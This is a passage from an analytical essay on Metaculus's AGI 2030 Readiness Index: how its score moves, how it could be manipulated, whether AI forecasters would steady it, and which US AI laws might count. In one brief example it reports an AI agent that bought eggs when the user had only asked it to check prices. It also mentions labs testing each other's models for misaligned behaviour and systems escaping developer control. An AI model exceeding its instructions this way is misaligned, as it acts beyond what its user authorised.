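| D. All leading labs collaborate | 10% to 15% | +1 |
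| **Total** | | **+29** |

The score goes from -28 to +1, although Congress has passed nothing and no lab has changed its practices yet.

News can also leave the score unchanged if its effects on different forecasts cancel out. For example, if faster progress in AI raised A by 10 percentage points and C by 20, the rise in A would add 8 points to the score and the rise in C would subtract 8.

### Forecasts that move together

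Suppose each forecast in the example typically moves by 5 percentage points in a month. A move of that size changes the score by 4 points for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. If the four forecasts always improve or worsen together, these changes add up and the score typically moves by 10 points a month. If the forecasts move independently, the changes partly cancel and the typical movement is the square root of 4² + 3² + 2² + 1², or about 5.5 points.

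Most real cases will lie between these extremes. If every pair of questions has the same correlation ρ, measured so that a higher value is favourable on every question, the typical movement is √(30 + 70ρ) points, or about 8 points when ρ is 0.5.

With eight equally weighted questions, the same 5-point changes would typically move the score by 3.5 points if the forecasts moved independently, and still by 10 if they moved together. Adding questions averages out the separate fluctuations but not the shared ones. The participants at The Curve wanted questions that were as independent as possible, which would also have made the score steadier, but several of their questions depend on the same few governments and companies.

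The score would move about half as much in a week as in a month, or roughly 2.5 to 5 points in the four-question example. If real forecasts fluctuate this much, a weekly shift of 2 or 3 points needs no special explanation.

### Jumps when a question resolves

The largest movements can come when a question resolves. As calculated earlier, if A resolved Yes while its forecast was still 30%, the score would rise by 56 points. A No, which is more likely, would lower it by 24, so the average change, weighted by probability, is zero.

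A jump of 56 points would mean that the law had surprised forecasters. Normally they would follow the bill through Congress and raise their forecasts along the way. If they had reached 95% by the day of the signing, the resolution would add only 4 points.

The readiness index may have few such jumps before the end of 2029. Its questions on the incident list and on collaboration are about the situation on January 1, 2030, so they cannot resolve early. Most of the final score will therefore become official within a few weeks of that date, when it is too late to act on it.

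### Changes in the questions

An index author can move the score without any change in the forecasts. Suppose the example index gains a fifth question on which Yes is good news, with a forecast of 5% and 20% of the weight. The four old questions then contribute 80% of -28, or -22.4, and the new one contributes -18. The score falls from -28 to about -40, although no forecaster has become more pessimistic.

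This probably happened to the readiness index. It opened while Metaculus was still finalising one question, on sharing the benefits of AI. That question has an eighth of the weight, so at its October 2025 forecast of 0.5% it would subtract about 12 points. A reader who compared the score before and after the question was added would see a fall and might look for bad news that didn't exist.

The score can also move because a question drops out. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. If that rate applied independently to each of the eight questions, the chance of at least one annulment would be 49%. Changing the weights can move the score too. In the example, equal weights took it from -28 to -37.5.

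Price indexes have the same problem because their list of goods has to change from time to time. Statisticians calculate the index with both the old and new lists at the changeover, then link the two series. Metaculus could do the same. In the example, it would publish both -28 and -40 on the day of the change, so that readers could subtract the 12 points due to the new question.

### Small and outdated crowds

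The community prediction can lag behind the news and then move suddenly, especially when few people forecast on a question. Suppose 51 people all give A a 30% chance, and a committee vote then justifies raising it to 50%. Under Metaculus's recency weights, the community prediction stays at 30% after eight of them raise their forecasts to 50%, because those eight forecasts have just under half the total weight. When a ninth person does the same, the community prediction jumps to 50% and the score rises by 16 points. Real forecasts are more spread out, so the change would be more gradual, but the score would still move days or weeks after the vote.

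The score can move even when no forecaster has changed their mind. Metaculus acknowledged in *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* that some forecasts grow stale, and introduced a button that lets users re-enter an old forecast at the same value. This keeps forecasts current, but it can also move the community prediction, because a reaffirmed forecast counts as new and gains weight. For example, a user who reaffirms a forecast of 80% pulls the median towards 80% without having learned anything.

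In one clear case, the democracy index moved late. According to Bright Line Watch, the forecast on a senior military leader joining a campaign was still 7% when Metaculus resolved the question as Yes, about six months after Nancy Lacore had filed to run for Congress. The index then jumped in response to an event from the winter. In his wish list for the index on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks for more forecasters and for existing ones to update more often. Experts typically make smaller but more frequent updates than other forecasters, according to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025).

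### Approaching deadlines

The probability that an event will happen by a deadline normally falls as the deadline approaches without it. Suppose Congress is equally likely to pass the audit law at any time over five years, with a 30% chance overall. After a year without a law, the chance for the remaining four is 1 − 0.7^0.8, or about 25%, and the score has fallen 4 points. After two and a half years, the chance is 16% and the score has fallen 11 points.

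The readiness index should drift down in a quiet year because most of its questions seem to be about helpful things that don't yet exist. Question C has the opposite effect once 2029 begins, since each month without an unevaluated release makes it more likely that the whole year will pass without one.

The democracy index shows the same effect. Bright Line Watch found that forecasts for 2025–26 had trended downward during 2026, partly because fewer days remained. When it adjusted for this by assuming a constant risk per day, as in the example above, most forecasts had been fairly stable since January. The exception was whether the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a high-profile opposition figure, for which the adjusted forecast rose. Readers of the unadjusted numbers could easily have missed that rise. Publishing an adjusted series beside the readiness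 score would make a slow decline much easier to interpret.

### Manipulation

Alexander raises the possibility of a hundred Democrats joining Metaculus and entering the most pessimistic answer to every question in the democracy index. Metaculus told him that it had good security and that medians are safer than means. Alexander thinks the index's best protection for now is that nobody cares enough to attack it.

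Using a median only partly protects the community prediction from extreme forecasts, because newer forecasts get more weight. Suppose ten newcomers join the 51 people who give A a 30% chance, and all ten enter 99%. A simple average would rise to 41%, and an ordinary median would stay at 30%. But the ten newest forecasts would have about 54% of the recency weight, so the community prediction would go to 99% until other people responded. The same ten accounts could push the readiness index close to either end of its scale by entering forecasts on all eight of its questions.

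There is no sign that anyone has tried to manipulate the score, and Metaculus might well notice and remove accounts that did. But the risk would grow if governments or companies began to act on the score. Alexander would prefer a real prediction market, where other traders have a financial reason to bet against a manipulator. He suggests putting copies of some questions on Polymarket and Kalshi as a backup.

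### Two real movements

The community prediction that at least one developer will release a frontier model in 2029 without a third-party evaluation rose from 60% in October 2025 to 75% in June 2026. A higher probability on this question means lower readiness, so if the question has an eighth of the weight, the rise took nearly 4 points off the score.

The number of forecasters rose from 49 to 63 over the same period. If none of the first 49 had updated, the 14 newcomers would have had about two-thirds of the recency weight, enough to produce the whole rise. The two figures could even come from largely different groups of people, because forecasts on a question that runs this long lapse after about six months by default. Those from October would no longer count in June unless the forecasters had renewed them or changed the setting.

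Informed forecasters may also have had reasons to raise their estimates. Beside sandman's question, Metaculus showed a related one about which leading labs would have their models evaluated for dangerous behaviour before 2026. In October 2025, forecasters gave Google DeepMind a 20% chance, Microsoft 4% and xAI 3%. If these labs went unevaluated, as forecasters expected, that would have strengthened the case that at least one developer would skip an outside evaluation in 2029. But the forecast for mandatory federal safety checks rose over the same months, which should have made an unevaluated release somewhat less likely.

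The direction of the change is therefore plausible, but we can learn little from its size. Metaculus could find out more by recalculating both figures using only the people who forecast on both dates.

The fall in the democracy index for 2027–28, from 47% to 39%, is harder to dismiss. Its 39 questions have equal weights, so their forecasts must have fallen by about 312 percentage points in total. No single forecast can fall by more than 100 points, so several must have fallen. The approaching deadline can't be the cause, because the period hadn't begun. An annulment can't explain much of the fall either, because even if Metaculus had removed a question with a forecast of 100%, the average would have fallen by only 1.4 points.

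The fall began in mid-December, just after the index formally launched as a tournament with $10,000 in prizes. This timing suggests that the launch caused the fall, rather than that autumn's political news, where Alexander looked for the cause. A prize competition attracts new forecasters and gives existing ones a reason to return. If the newcomers were less worried than the early participants, or had researched the questions more carefully, the recency weights would have moved the index quickly toward their views.

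The political scientists were not competing for the prizes, so the improvement in their ratings, much of which had come by the turn of the year, suggests that there was also some real news. But it doesn't show how much of the 8-point fall the news explains. To estimate that, Metaculus could again compare the forecasts of people who forecast both before and after the launch.

### Why sound forecasts should not drift predictably

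A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance but expects to give it 40% next month should already give it 40%. If forecasts take account of everything known so far, only new information can change them, and nobody can predict whether it will move them up or down. A series with this property is called a martingale. The index score has the same property because it is a weighted sum of forecasts. Three months of decline are therefore no reason to expect a fourth, unless forecasters are slow to update.

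The slide towards a deadline is consistent with this rule. In the first year of the audit law example, there is about a 7% chance that Congress passes the law and the forecast jumps from 30% to 100%, and about a 93% chance that it doesn't and the forecast slips to 25%. The average change is zero, but readers are much more likely to see the small fall than the large rise.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned the rule into a test that doesn't require knowing the correct forecast. They define a forecast's movement as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. Uncertainty is therefore highest at 50%. For a forecaster who updates rationally, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

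Two coin tosses show how this works. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands on tails, the chance falls to zero, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands on heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

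Question A starts at 30%, so its expected total movement until it resolves is 0.21. If its forecast switched between 30% and 50% every month for a year, the movement would be 12 × 0.04 = 0.48, more than twice the expected total, and forecasters would be hardly any closer to an answer. That would be a reason to suspect overreaction. The actual rise from 60% to 75% shows no sign of overreaction, because its movement was 0.0225 while uncertainty fell by 0.0525.

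Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year usually showed the same tendency in the second half, so it was partly personal. Random errors in recording beliefs would have had to be implausibly large to explain the result. In simple models, forecasts move too much when people overreact to news or neglect what was already known, and too little when they underreact or have confirmation bias.

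These were individuals' forecasts, and a crowd's median may be steadier because some individual errors cancel. Augenblick and Rabin found only about 5% too much movement in sports markets on the betting exchange Betfair, after removing very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. A Metaculus question with 50 unpaid forecasters probably has more excess movement than Betfair and less than individuals' forecasts, though nobody has measured this for the readiness index.

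The errors may also depend on the strength of the evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If Metaculus forecasters do the same, many of the small weekly changes in an index are larger than the evidence justifies, while a major event such as a new law moves the index too little at first.

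*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that Metaculus predictions were less accurate on questions whose forecasts moved more, with a correlation of 0.262. This is hard to interpret because rational forecasts would show a similar pattern. Questions that start near 50% are more uncertain, so their forecasts tend to move more, and they are also harder to predict.

To apply the test to an index score, we also need to know how widely the final score could vary. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without this information, no path of an expected value is suspicious, however erratic. The rule is that the expected sum of squared changes equals the variance of the final score. In the four-question example, this variance is 2,544 if the answers are independent and 5,736 in the dependent case described earlier, where favourable answers always arrive in the same order.

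Over five years, the squares of monthly movements of 5.5 points would add up to about 1,800, and those of 10-point movements to 6,000. The second total is more than twice what we should expect if the answers are independent, but roughly normal if they are dependent. If we don't know how the answers are related, we can use only the limits of the scale, which cap the expected total for an index starting at -28 at 128 × 72 = 9,216. That cap is so high that only very large swings would exceed it.

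Testing the separate questions avoids this difficulty, but eight are too few. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only for data with a total movement of at least 3 or, for questions followed until they resolve, a total initial uncertainty of at least 3. Each question's initial uncertainty is at most 0.25, so eight questions can't total more than 2. The 39 questions in the democracy index could pass this threshold, as could the hundreds of other AI questions on Metaculus. Testing those AI questions would show whether the Metaculus crowd generally overreacts to AI news. If it does, readers could discount movements in the readiness index.

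### Whether AI forecasters would make the score steadier

AI forecasters could remove several causes of false movement. They can revisit every question on a schedule, so forecasts don't have to go stale, and their operators can keep the number of forecasts per question constant. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that FutureSearch's system answered a question about the common cold in five minutes for $8. At that price, updating all eight questions every week would cost about $3,300 a year.

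AI forecasters would also add a different kind of noise. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, note that the same system can give different answers to the same question. Its sampling is random, its searches may find different pages, and some randomness in the computation can't generally be switched off. If forecasts varied by 4 percentage points from run to run, the example index would vary by about 4.4 points even without any news. Averaging 16 runs would reduce this to about 1.1 points.

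Averaging repeated runs does not remove an error that all of them share. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose two systems assign probabilities of 60% and 80% to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The variance of their forecasts is 0.01, so the combined forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. If both had forecast 70%, averaging would not have reduced the error.

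Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested this with five models on 113 Metaculus questions. Most of the leading models made very similar predictions. The best combination of five forecasts used four different models, of which Grok 4 was the hardest to replace. It ranked only third by itself, but its predictions differed more from the others. Leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 each. The test set was small, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, also concludes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. An index based on 100 runs of similar models could therefore be very steady and still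 be wrong.

AI forecasters can also update badly. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated confidence before and after reasoning, including on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The starting belief predicted the direction of the change, which should not happen under rational updating. Models tended to become more confident in whatever they had first thought, and those that did this more had worse Brier scores. The study covered models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, and measured changes within one session rather than from month to month. Operators could run a similar check on a newer system before using it for an index. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied this test and Augenblick and Rabin's to AI agents, but warns that noise biases the two tests in the same direction.

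Frequent revision matters as much as the forecaster's skill. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of a group of models had about twice the Brier score of a human prediction market (lower is better). The paper attributes the gap to repeated trading, which combines what different traders know, and notes that an earlier AI crowd had matched a panel of people who each forecast only once. A five-year Metaculus question that few people visit may be more like that panel than like a busy market, so AI forecasters could be more useful there.

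Replacing the crowd outright, however, would itself make the score jump. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) compared forecasts for ten events in 2025–26. Mantic's system rated most of them less likely than either the experts or the Metaculus crowd did, and its explanations repeatedly cited historical precedents. It gave an 18% chance that the government would try to revoke a naturalised citizen's citizenship over later conduct, compared with 53% from the experts and 60% from the crowd. The event happened, though one result doesn't settle which source is better. Reliance on precedent is a particular concern for an index about AI, which has few precedents. Alexander similarly cautions that AI forecasters have been tested heavily on elections and wars but much less on long-term or very unusual events, and that AI experts have sometimes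 predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters.

Upgrading an AI forecaster to a newer model could cause a similar jump. Operators would therefore need to run the old and new versions side by side for a while, as an index author should when adding a question.

It is safer to keep the human score, publish an AI score next to it, and check the facts when the two disagree widely. In Bright Line Watch's July 2026 comparison, such disagreements revealed the two overlooked events described earlier and the faulty question about mergers. In four other cases, the AI forecasters' evidence was not enough to resolve the question. Bosse and colleagues found that an expert needed about 13 minutes to resolve a question carefully, so checking all seven cases would have taken about an hour and a half.

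## Whether the score measures readiness for AGI

The index may not measure readiness for AGI, even if its score is steady and the forecasts behind it are accurate. Metaculus presents it as an answer to whether forecasters expect us to be prepared for AGI "if it arrives in 2030", but forecasters answer the component questions without assuming that AGI arrives then. The average also lets good news on one question offset bad news on another, and it doesn't show how the answers are related. The questions may also miss much of what governments and AI companies are doing.

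### Forecasts without the "if"

The known component questions leave out the workshop's assumption about AGI, so forecasters enter an average over every future they consider possible. Answering the index page's question instead requires conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens.

Using forecasts conditional on AGI can change the score a lot. In the four-question example, suppose there is a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and that the audit law (A) has a 60% chance if AGI comes, perhaps because the last steps towards it alarm Congress. The overall forecast for A is 30%, so the law must have a 20% chance if AGI doesn't come, since 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. A takes 16 points off the score at 30% but adds 8 at 60%, so using the conditional forecast for this one question raises the score from -28 to -4, even though no forecaster has changed their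 mind.

The correction could also lower the score. If AGI came soon, legislators would have had little time to prepare for it. If that left the law with only a 10% chance, the conditional score would be -44.

Ordinary forecasts constrain the conditional score very little when AGI is unlikely. With a 25% chance of AGI, the four forecasts in the example are consistent with any conditional score from -100 to 88. With a 75% chance, the score must lie between -67 and -4, because futures with AGI then make up most of the average.

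How much the missing "if" matters for the real index depends on the definition of AGI. Metaculus forecasters give 8 November 2030 as the median date for the first general AI system, and a 25% chance that it comes before 26 March 2028. If we spread the probability evenly between those dates, there is about a 42% chance that the system will exist by 1 January 2030. The chance that it arrives during 2030, as the workshop assumed, is only about 9%. For the first "weakly general" system, forecasters give a 75% chance of arrival before November 2029. On that definition, AGI already exists in most of the futures they are averaging, so the missing "if" matters less.

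The score could also count measures taken after AGI arrives, too late to prepare anyone for it. If AGI came in 2028 and the US government responded by opening an incident list in 2029, the list would count as readiness in January 2030.

Metaculus could ask for conditional forecasts. It has run conditional pairs, in which people make one forecast assuming that an event happens and another assuming that it doesn't. In one pair, 15 forecasters expected AGI in May 2030 if three AI labs constrained their systems' capabilities before 2026, and in April 2028 otherwise. The condition was not met, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast. Metaculus also has a series of questions set five years after AGI, whenever it arrives. An index author could similarly ask about the day before AGI is announced, which would restore the workshop's timing of "right before AGI arrives", but such a question might not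 resolve for decades.

Defenders of the index argue that conditional forecasts are difficult and attract less effort when the condition is improbable. Many of the forecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study initially contradicted themselves when making such forecasts. If a question counted only when AGI arrived during 2030, there would be about a 91% chance that Metaculus would annul it, so few people would spend much time researching it. Defenders also argue that an audit law or an incident list would be useful whenever AGI comes, so it is worth knowing whether they will exist in 2030.

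This defence justifies the questions better than it justifies the index's name. Without the condition, the score is a forecast of how many of the chosen arrangements will exist around the start of 2030. Metaculus could make the name much more accurate by adding conditional versions of two or three questions, using the broader condition that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, which has about an even chance. The audit law is an obvious candidate. The question on sharing the benefits of AI is less promising, because forecasters seem pessimistic about this even when they assume AGI. They give only a 1% chance that a windfall clause (a company's promise to share exceptionally large profits) will have taken effect by five years after AGI.

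### Strong items and missing ones

In a weighted average, a strong item can make up for a missing one. Suppose that in the example a government drops the audit law but commits to the incident list. The forecast for A falls from 30% to 7.5%, and the forecast for B rises from 60% to 90%. The two changes cancel, so the score stays at -28. But the incident list only records accidents that have already happened, so it can't replace audits that might have prevented them.

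Other ways of combining the forecasts lower the score more when one item is weak. One is the geometric mean, which raises each question's chance of a favourable answer to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. In the example this is 0.3^0.4 × 0.6^0.3 × 0.25^0.2 × 0.1^0.1, or about 0.32, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary average. The strictest, a weakest-item rule, uses only the lowest chance. The table shows all three on the index's scale from -100 to 100.

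| Forecasts | Weighted average | Geometric mean | Weakest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | -28 | -36 | -80 |
| A falls to 7.5% and B rises to 90% | -28 | -59 | -85 |
| Only D changes, falling from 10% to 0.5% | -30 | -53 | -99 |

The last row matters because 0.5% is the actual forecast probability of a global mechanism to share the benefits of AI. Across the four component questions with known forecasts, the chance of a favourable answer has an arithmetic mean of about 22%, a geometric mean of 9% and a minimum of 0.5%.

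An average score can hide the almost entire absence of an essential ability, as one score for AI systems themselves shows. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* describes a framework that measures how close a model is to AGI by testing a range of cognitive abilities. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 58%, but current models score close to 0% on storing long-term memories, so they have to relearn the context in every interaction.

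But a geometric mean would have put both models near zero and hidden the large improvement from one to the other. A weakest-item readiness score would have the same problem. If the forecast for the benefit-sharing mechanism stayed at 0.5%, the score would remain at -99 even if governments passed audit laws and every lab opened its models to outside evaluators.

A geometric mean is also poorly suited to yes-or-no questions. The United Nations switched the Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010, so that high income could no longer fully make up for poor health. That works because health and income come in degrees. After a forecasting question resolves, the chance of a favourable answer is either 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. The example index would therefore finish at -100 unless all four answers were favourable. If the answers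 are independent, the expected final score under this rule would be about -99, so the current -36 would not be a forecast of the final score. The index would lose the property that gives the linear score its meaning.

Whether it is a fault that a high forecast can offset a low one depends on how far one arrangement can substitute for the other. Outside evaluation of every new model would provide some of the scrutiny that an audit law is meant to provide, so it is reasonable for C to offset A to some extent. If the index included a mechanism for sharing benefits, nothing else in the example could substitute for it. Defenders of the weighted average can therefore keep it, since it is easy to explain, but they should print the lowest forecast next to it so that readers can see whether a respectable score includes something that almost nobody expects to happen.

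### Different futures with the same score

If every question in the example has a 50% chance of a favourable answer, the score is 0 whatever the weights. But that score is compatible with very different beliefs about 2030, depending on whether the answers are correlated.

| How the answers are related | Possible final scores | Chance that all four are unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| All favourable or all unfavourable together | -100 or 100, equally likely | 50% |
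| Independent | -100 to 100, with a 62.5% chance of landing between -40 and 40 | 6% |
| A and D are favourable exactly when B and C are not | Always 0 | 0% |

The last column matters if safeguards back one another up. An AI developer might keep a dangerous flaw out of its staff's reports but fail to hide it from auditors, or hide it from auditors but not from another lab's researchers. If a catastrophe required every safeguard to be missing, it would be possible in half of the futures in the first row and none of the futures in the last row.

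In the real index, the answers are probably correlated to some degree. For their AI Pathways project, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, wrote four scenarios for the world in 2030. The scenarios depended on how fast AI improves and whether one power comes to dominate it, and on whether labs and countries cooperate or compete. The team then asked experts which developments would push the world towards each scenario, and combined their views with probabilities from experts and Metaculus's professional forecasters.

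Whether labs and countries cooperate or compete would affect several component questions at once. If they were racing one another in 2029, labs would be less willing to work together and more tempted to skip an outside evaluation, and governments would be less likely to agree to share the benefits. The effect on legislation is harder to predict, because a reckless race might cause an accident that led to an audit law. The best guess lies between the first two rows of the table, with a higher risk that every question turns out badly than if the answers were independent.

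Defenders can reply that an average isn't meant to describe the spread of outcomes. The index page also lists the separate forecasts, but they don't help here because they are 50% in every row. Scenarios like those in AI Pathways do preserve the connections between events, but they take a team of experts to write and don't provide a single figure to follow.

An easier remedy would be for Metaculus to open one more question, outside the index, on whether the final score will be below -50. Forecasters would have to consider how the answers to the index's questions are correlated, and Metaculus could resolve the new question using the published formula. In the example, the correct forecast would be 50% for the first row, 19% for the second and 0% for the third.

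### Laws that might count

Since the workshop, three US states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to METR (2026), state laws of this kind require each large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties and protects its models from theft, and the commitments in the framework are legally binding. The risks in SB 53 include help with weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes on their own, and systems that escape their developers' control.

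The legislation question has three requirements: transparency, compliance with responsible scaling policies, and an outside audit. California and New York come close to meeting the first two through binding frameworks, but they don't require an outside audit. The Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

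If a state law is enough, the main doubts are whether Illinois will repeal its law or Congress will override it. If the law has to be federal, none of the three state laws counts. In the four-question example, raising the forecast for question A from 30% to 95% would lift the score from -28 to 24. One clause in the resolution rules could therefore determine whether the index indicates a world mostly unprepared or more ready than not.

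The outlook for a federal law is uncertain. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 45% chance that the United States would require accredited bodies to evaluate some AI systems for global catastrophic risks before 2035, five years after the index's questions close. They made this forecast before the autumn's new bills and before Democrats won both houses of Congress, so it may now be too low.

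*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer (2026), describes three major federal proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law, but all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They are at least as relevant to outside evaluation (C) as to the audit law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, which would make an unevaluated release in 2029 much less likely. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, so it would have to become law by mid-2027 for them to cover all of 2029.

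Even compulsory evaluation might not prevent a Yes on C, the unfavourable answer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised an earlier proposal that would have required CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not have blocked a release, and developers could have gone ahead if it missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would have depended on CAISI's staffing. Under such a law, one overdue evaluation in 2029 could be enough for a Yes on C.

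Governments can get models evaluated without a new law. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments, and released it to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. If developers and officials do the same in 2029, the answer to question C will depend on whether a government agency counts as a third party and whether a limited preview counts as a release.

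### Incident reports, collaboration and shared benefits

The states' new reporting duties would not resolve the incident list question as Yes, because Metaculus requires a public list that the US government maintains and the developers' reports go to state officials. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. California's emergency services office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information from the reports.

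A duty to report and a public list are separate choices. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) sets out seven such choices, including who submits reports, who receives them, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards. A government could collect reports of every serious incident in confidence, investigate each one and warn other developers, and still get a No. That system might well leave the country better prepared than a voluntary public list that developers ignored, which could get a Yes.

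Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes advocates who think a federal database would build trust and help companies make their products more reliable. The article also cites an OECD database in which incidents rose by almost 50% between April and October. People use the word "incident" loosely. One of the article's examples is an AI agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check prices.

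Defining a reportable incident could delay a federal list for years. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition four years later. An AI law passed in 2027 with the same delay would miss the index's date of January 1, 2030.

The leading labs already do some safety work together. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for signs of misaligned behaviour, and both published the results that August. A similar project running on January 1, 2030 might count for those two labs. The question seems to require little collaboration, since its short title on Metaculus is "AI labs collaborate at least a little on safety in 2030?" The 11% forecast therefore probably reflects the requirement that every frontier lab take part.

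This caution is easier to understand alongside another Metaculus question, short-titled "Leading Lab No Safety", which resolved Yes for 2026. In June 2026, forecasters gave a 28% chance that it would resolve Yes for 2030. The title suggests that the question asks whether a leading lab has no safety team. If so, one such lab would almost certainly mean a No on the collaboration question.

There is little to compare with the 0.5% forecast for sharing the benefits of AI. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) found that AI governance lacked systematic mechanisms for giving people around the world fair access while managing the risks, and they proposed a framework for creating them. The forecast is not obviously too low, because a proposal is still far from a working global mechanism.

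### When a Yes means less than it seems

A law can make the legislation question resolve as Yes and still protect people less over time. The Illinois auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, so a developer that removes a promise from its framework before the audit can pass without keeping it. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covers a third-party review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

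Defenders can reply that a question can't resolve unless someone sets a threshold, and that a binding law is still better than a voluntary promise. A developer that weakens a public framework also has to do so in view of regulators and journalists. These points are fair, but a high final score would still show only that certain institutions existed. Judging how well they worked would take other evidence.

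### What the questions leave out

The organisers originally had a broader scope in mind. Before the workshop, Metaculus' *The Curve* page described initial questions ranging "from governance to energy demands to social resilience". The five known questions in the index are about law, oversight, cooperation between labs and the distribution of benefits. None covers energy, unemployment, defence against AI-enabled attacks or public trust, though some of the remaining three might.

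The most important gap would be that the score leaves out technical progress on making AGI do what people intend. In the four-question example, the score would be 100 if governments and labs had made all four arrangements, even if nobody knew how to make AGI do this. It would be -100 if researchers had solved that problem but governments had done nothing.

One of the missing questions may fill this gap. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025) covers the share of experts who will consider alignment techniques sufficient. Its page has no index tag, but it has the same opening and closing dates as the index's question about unevaluated releases, which suggests that it belongs to the index. With 25 forecasters, the median was about 30%, and the middle half of the probability lay between 18% and 50%. By June 2026, with 37 forecasters, the median was about 20%.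 If the question is in the index, Metaculus must have a rule for converting the percentage into points. A proportional rule could mislead, because most people would consider it a failure if only 20% of experts were satisfied.

The known questions also focus on the United States. The incident list has to be American, and the legislation may have to be too. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess and reduce the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company that followed the code everywhere would improve readiness well beyond Europe, but this might not change the answer to any of the five known questions.

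The best defence of a short list is that eight questions can indicate how a government would do on many others. A government capable of running a public incident list is probably competent in other ways too. This is plausible for laws and institutions, which depend on the same legislators and officials, but much less so for alignment research, because legislation can't make a technique work. Metaculus asks on the index page which factors are missing, so its staff evidently don't regard the list as complete.

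### The AI Safety Index as a check

FLI's AI Safety Index, published twice a year, grades what AI companies do now and includes no forecasts. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that, for the summer 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six domains, covering matters such as transparency, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the domains. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) adds that the industry as a whole failed on threats to human existence.

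| | AGI 2030 Readiness Index | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Laws, institutions and lab practices | AI companies |
| Period | Around the start of 2030 | The present |
| Source of the figures | Crowd forecasts | Grades from seven experts |
| Form of the result | One score, with its component forecasts | A grade for each company in each domain |
| When readers can check it | From January 2030 | At once, against companies' published policies and conduct |

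The AI Safety Index grades the present, so it avoids the problem of the missing "if" condition and doesn't have to wait for questions to resolve. It can also capture changes in quality that a yes-or-no question misses. NPR's story on weakened commitments appeared in the same week and probably concerns the same review, so the two reports should not count as independent evidence.

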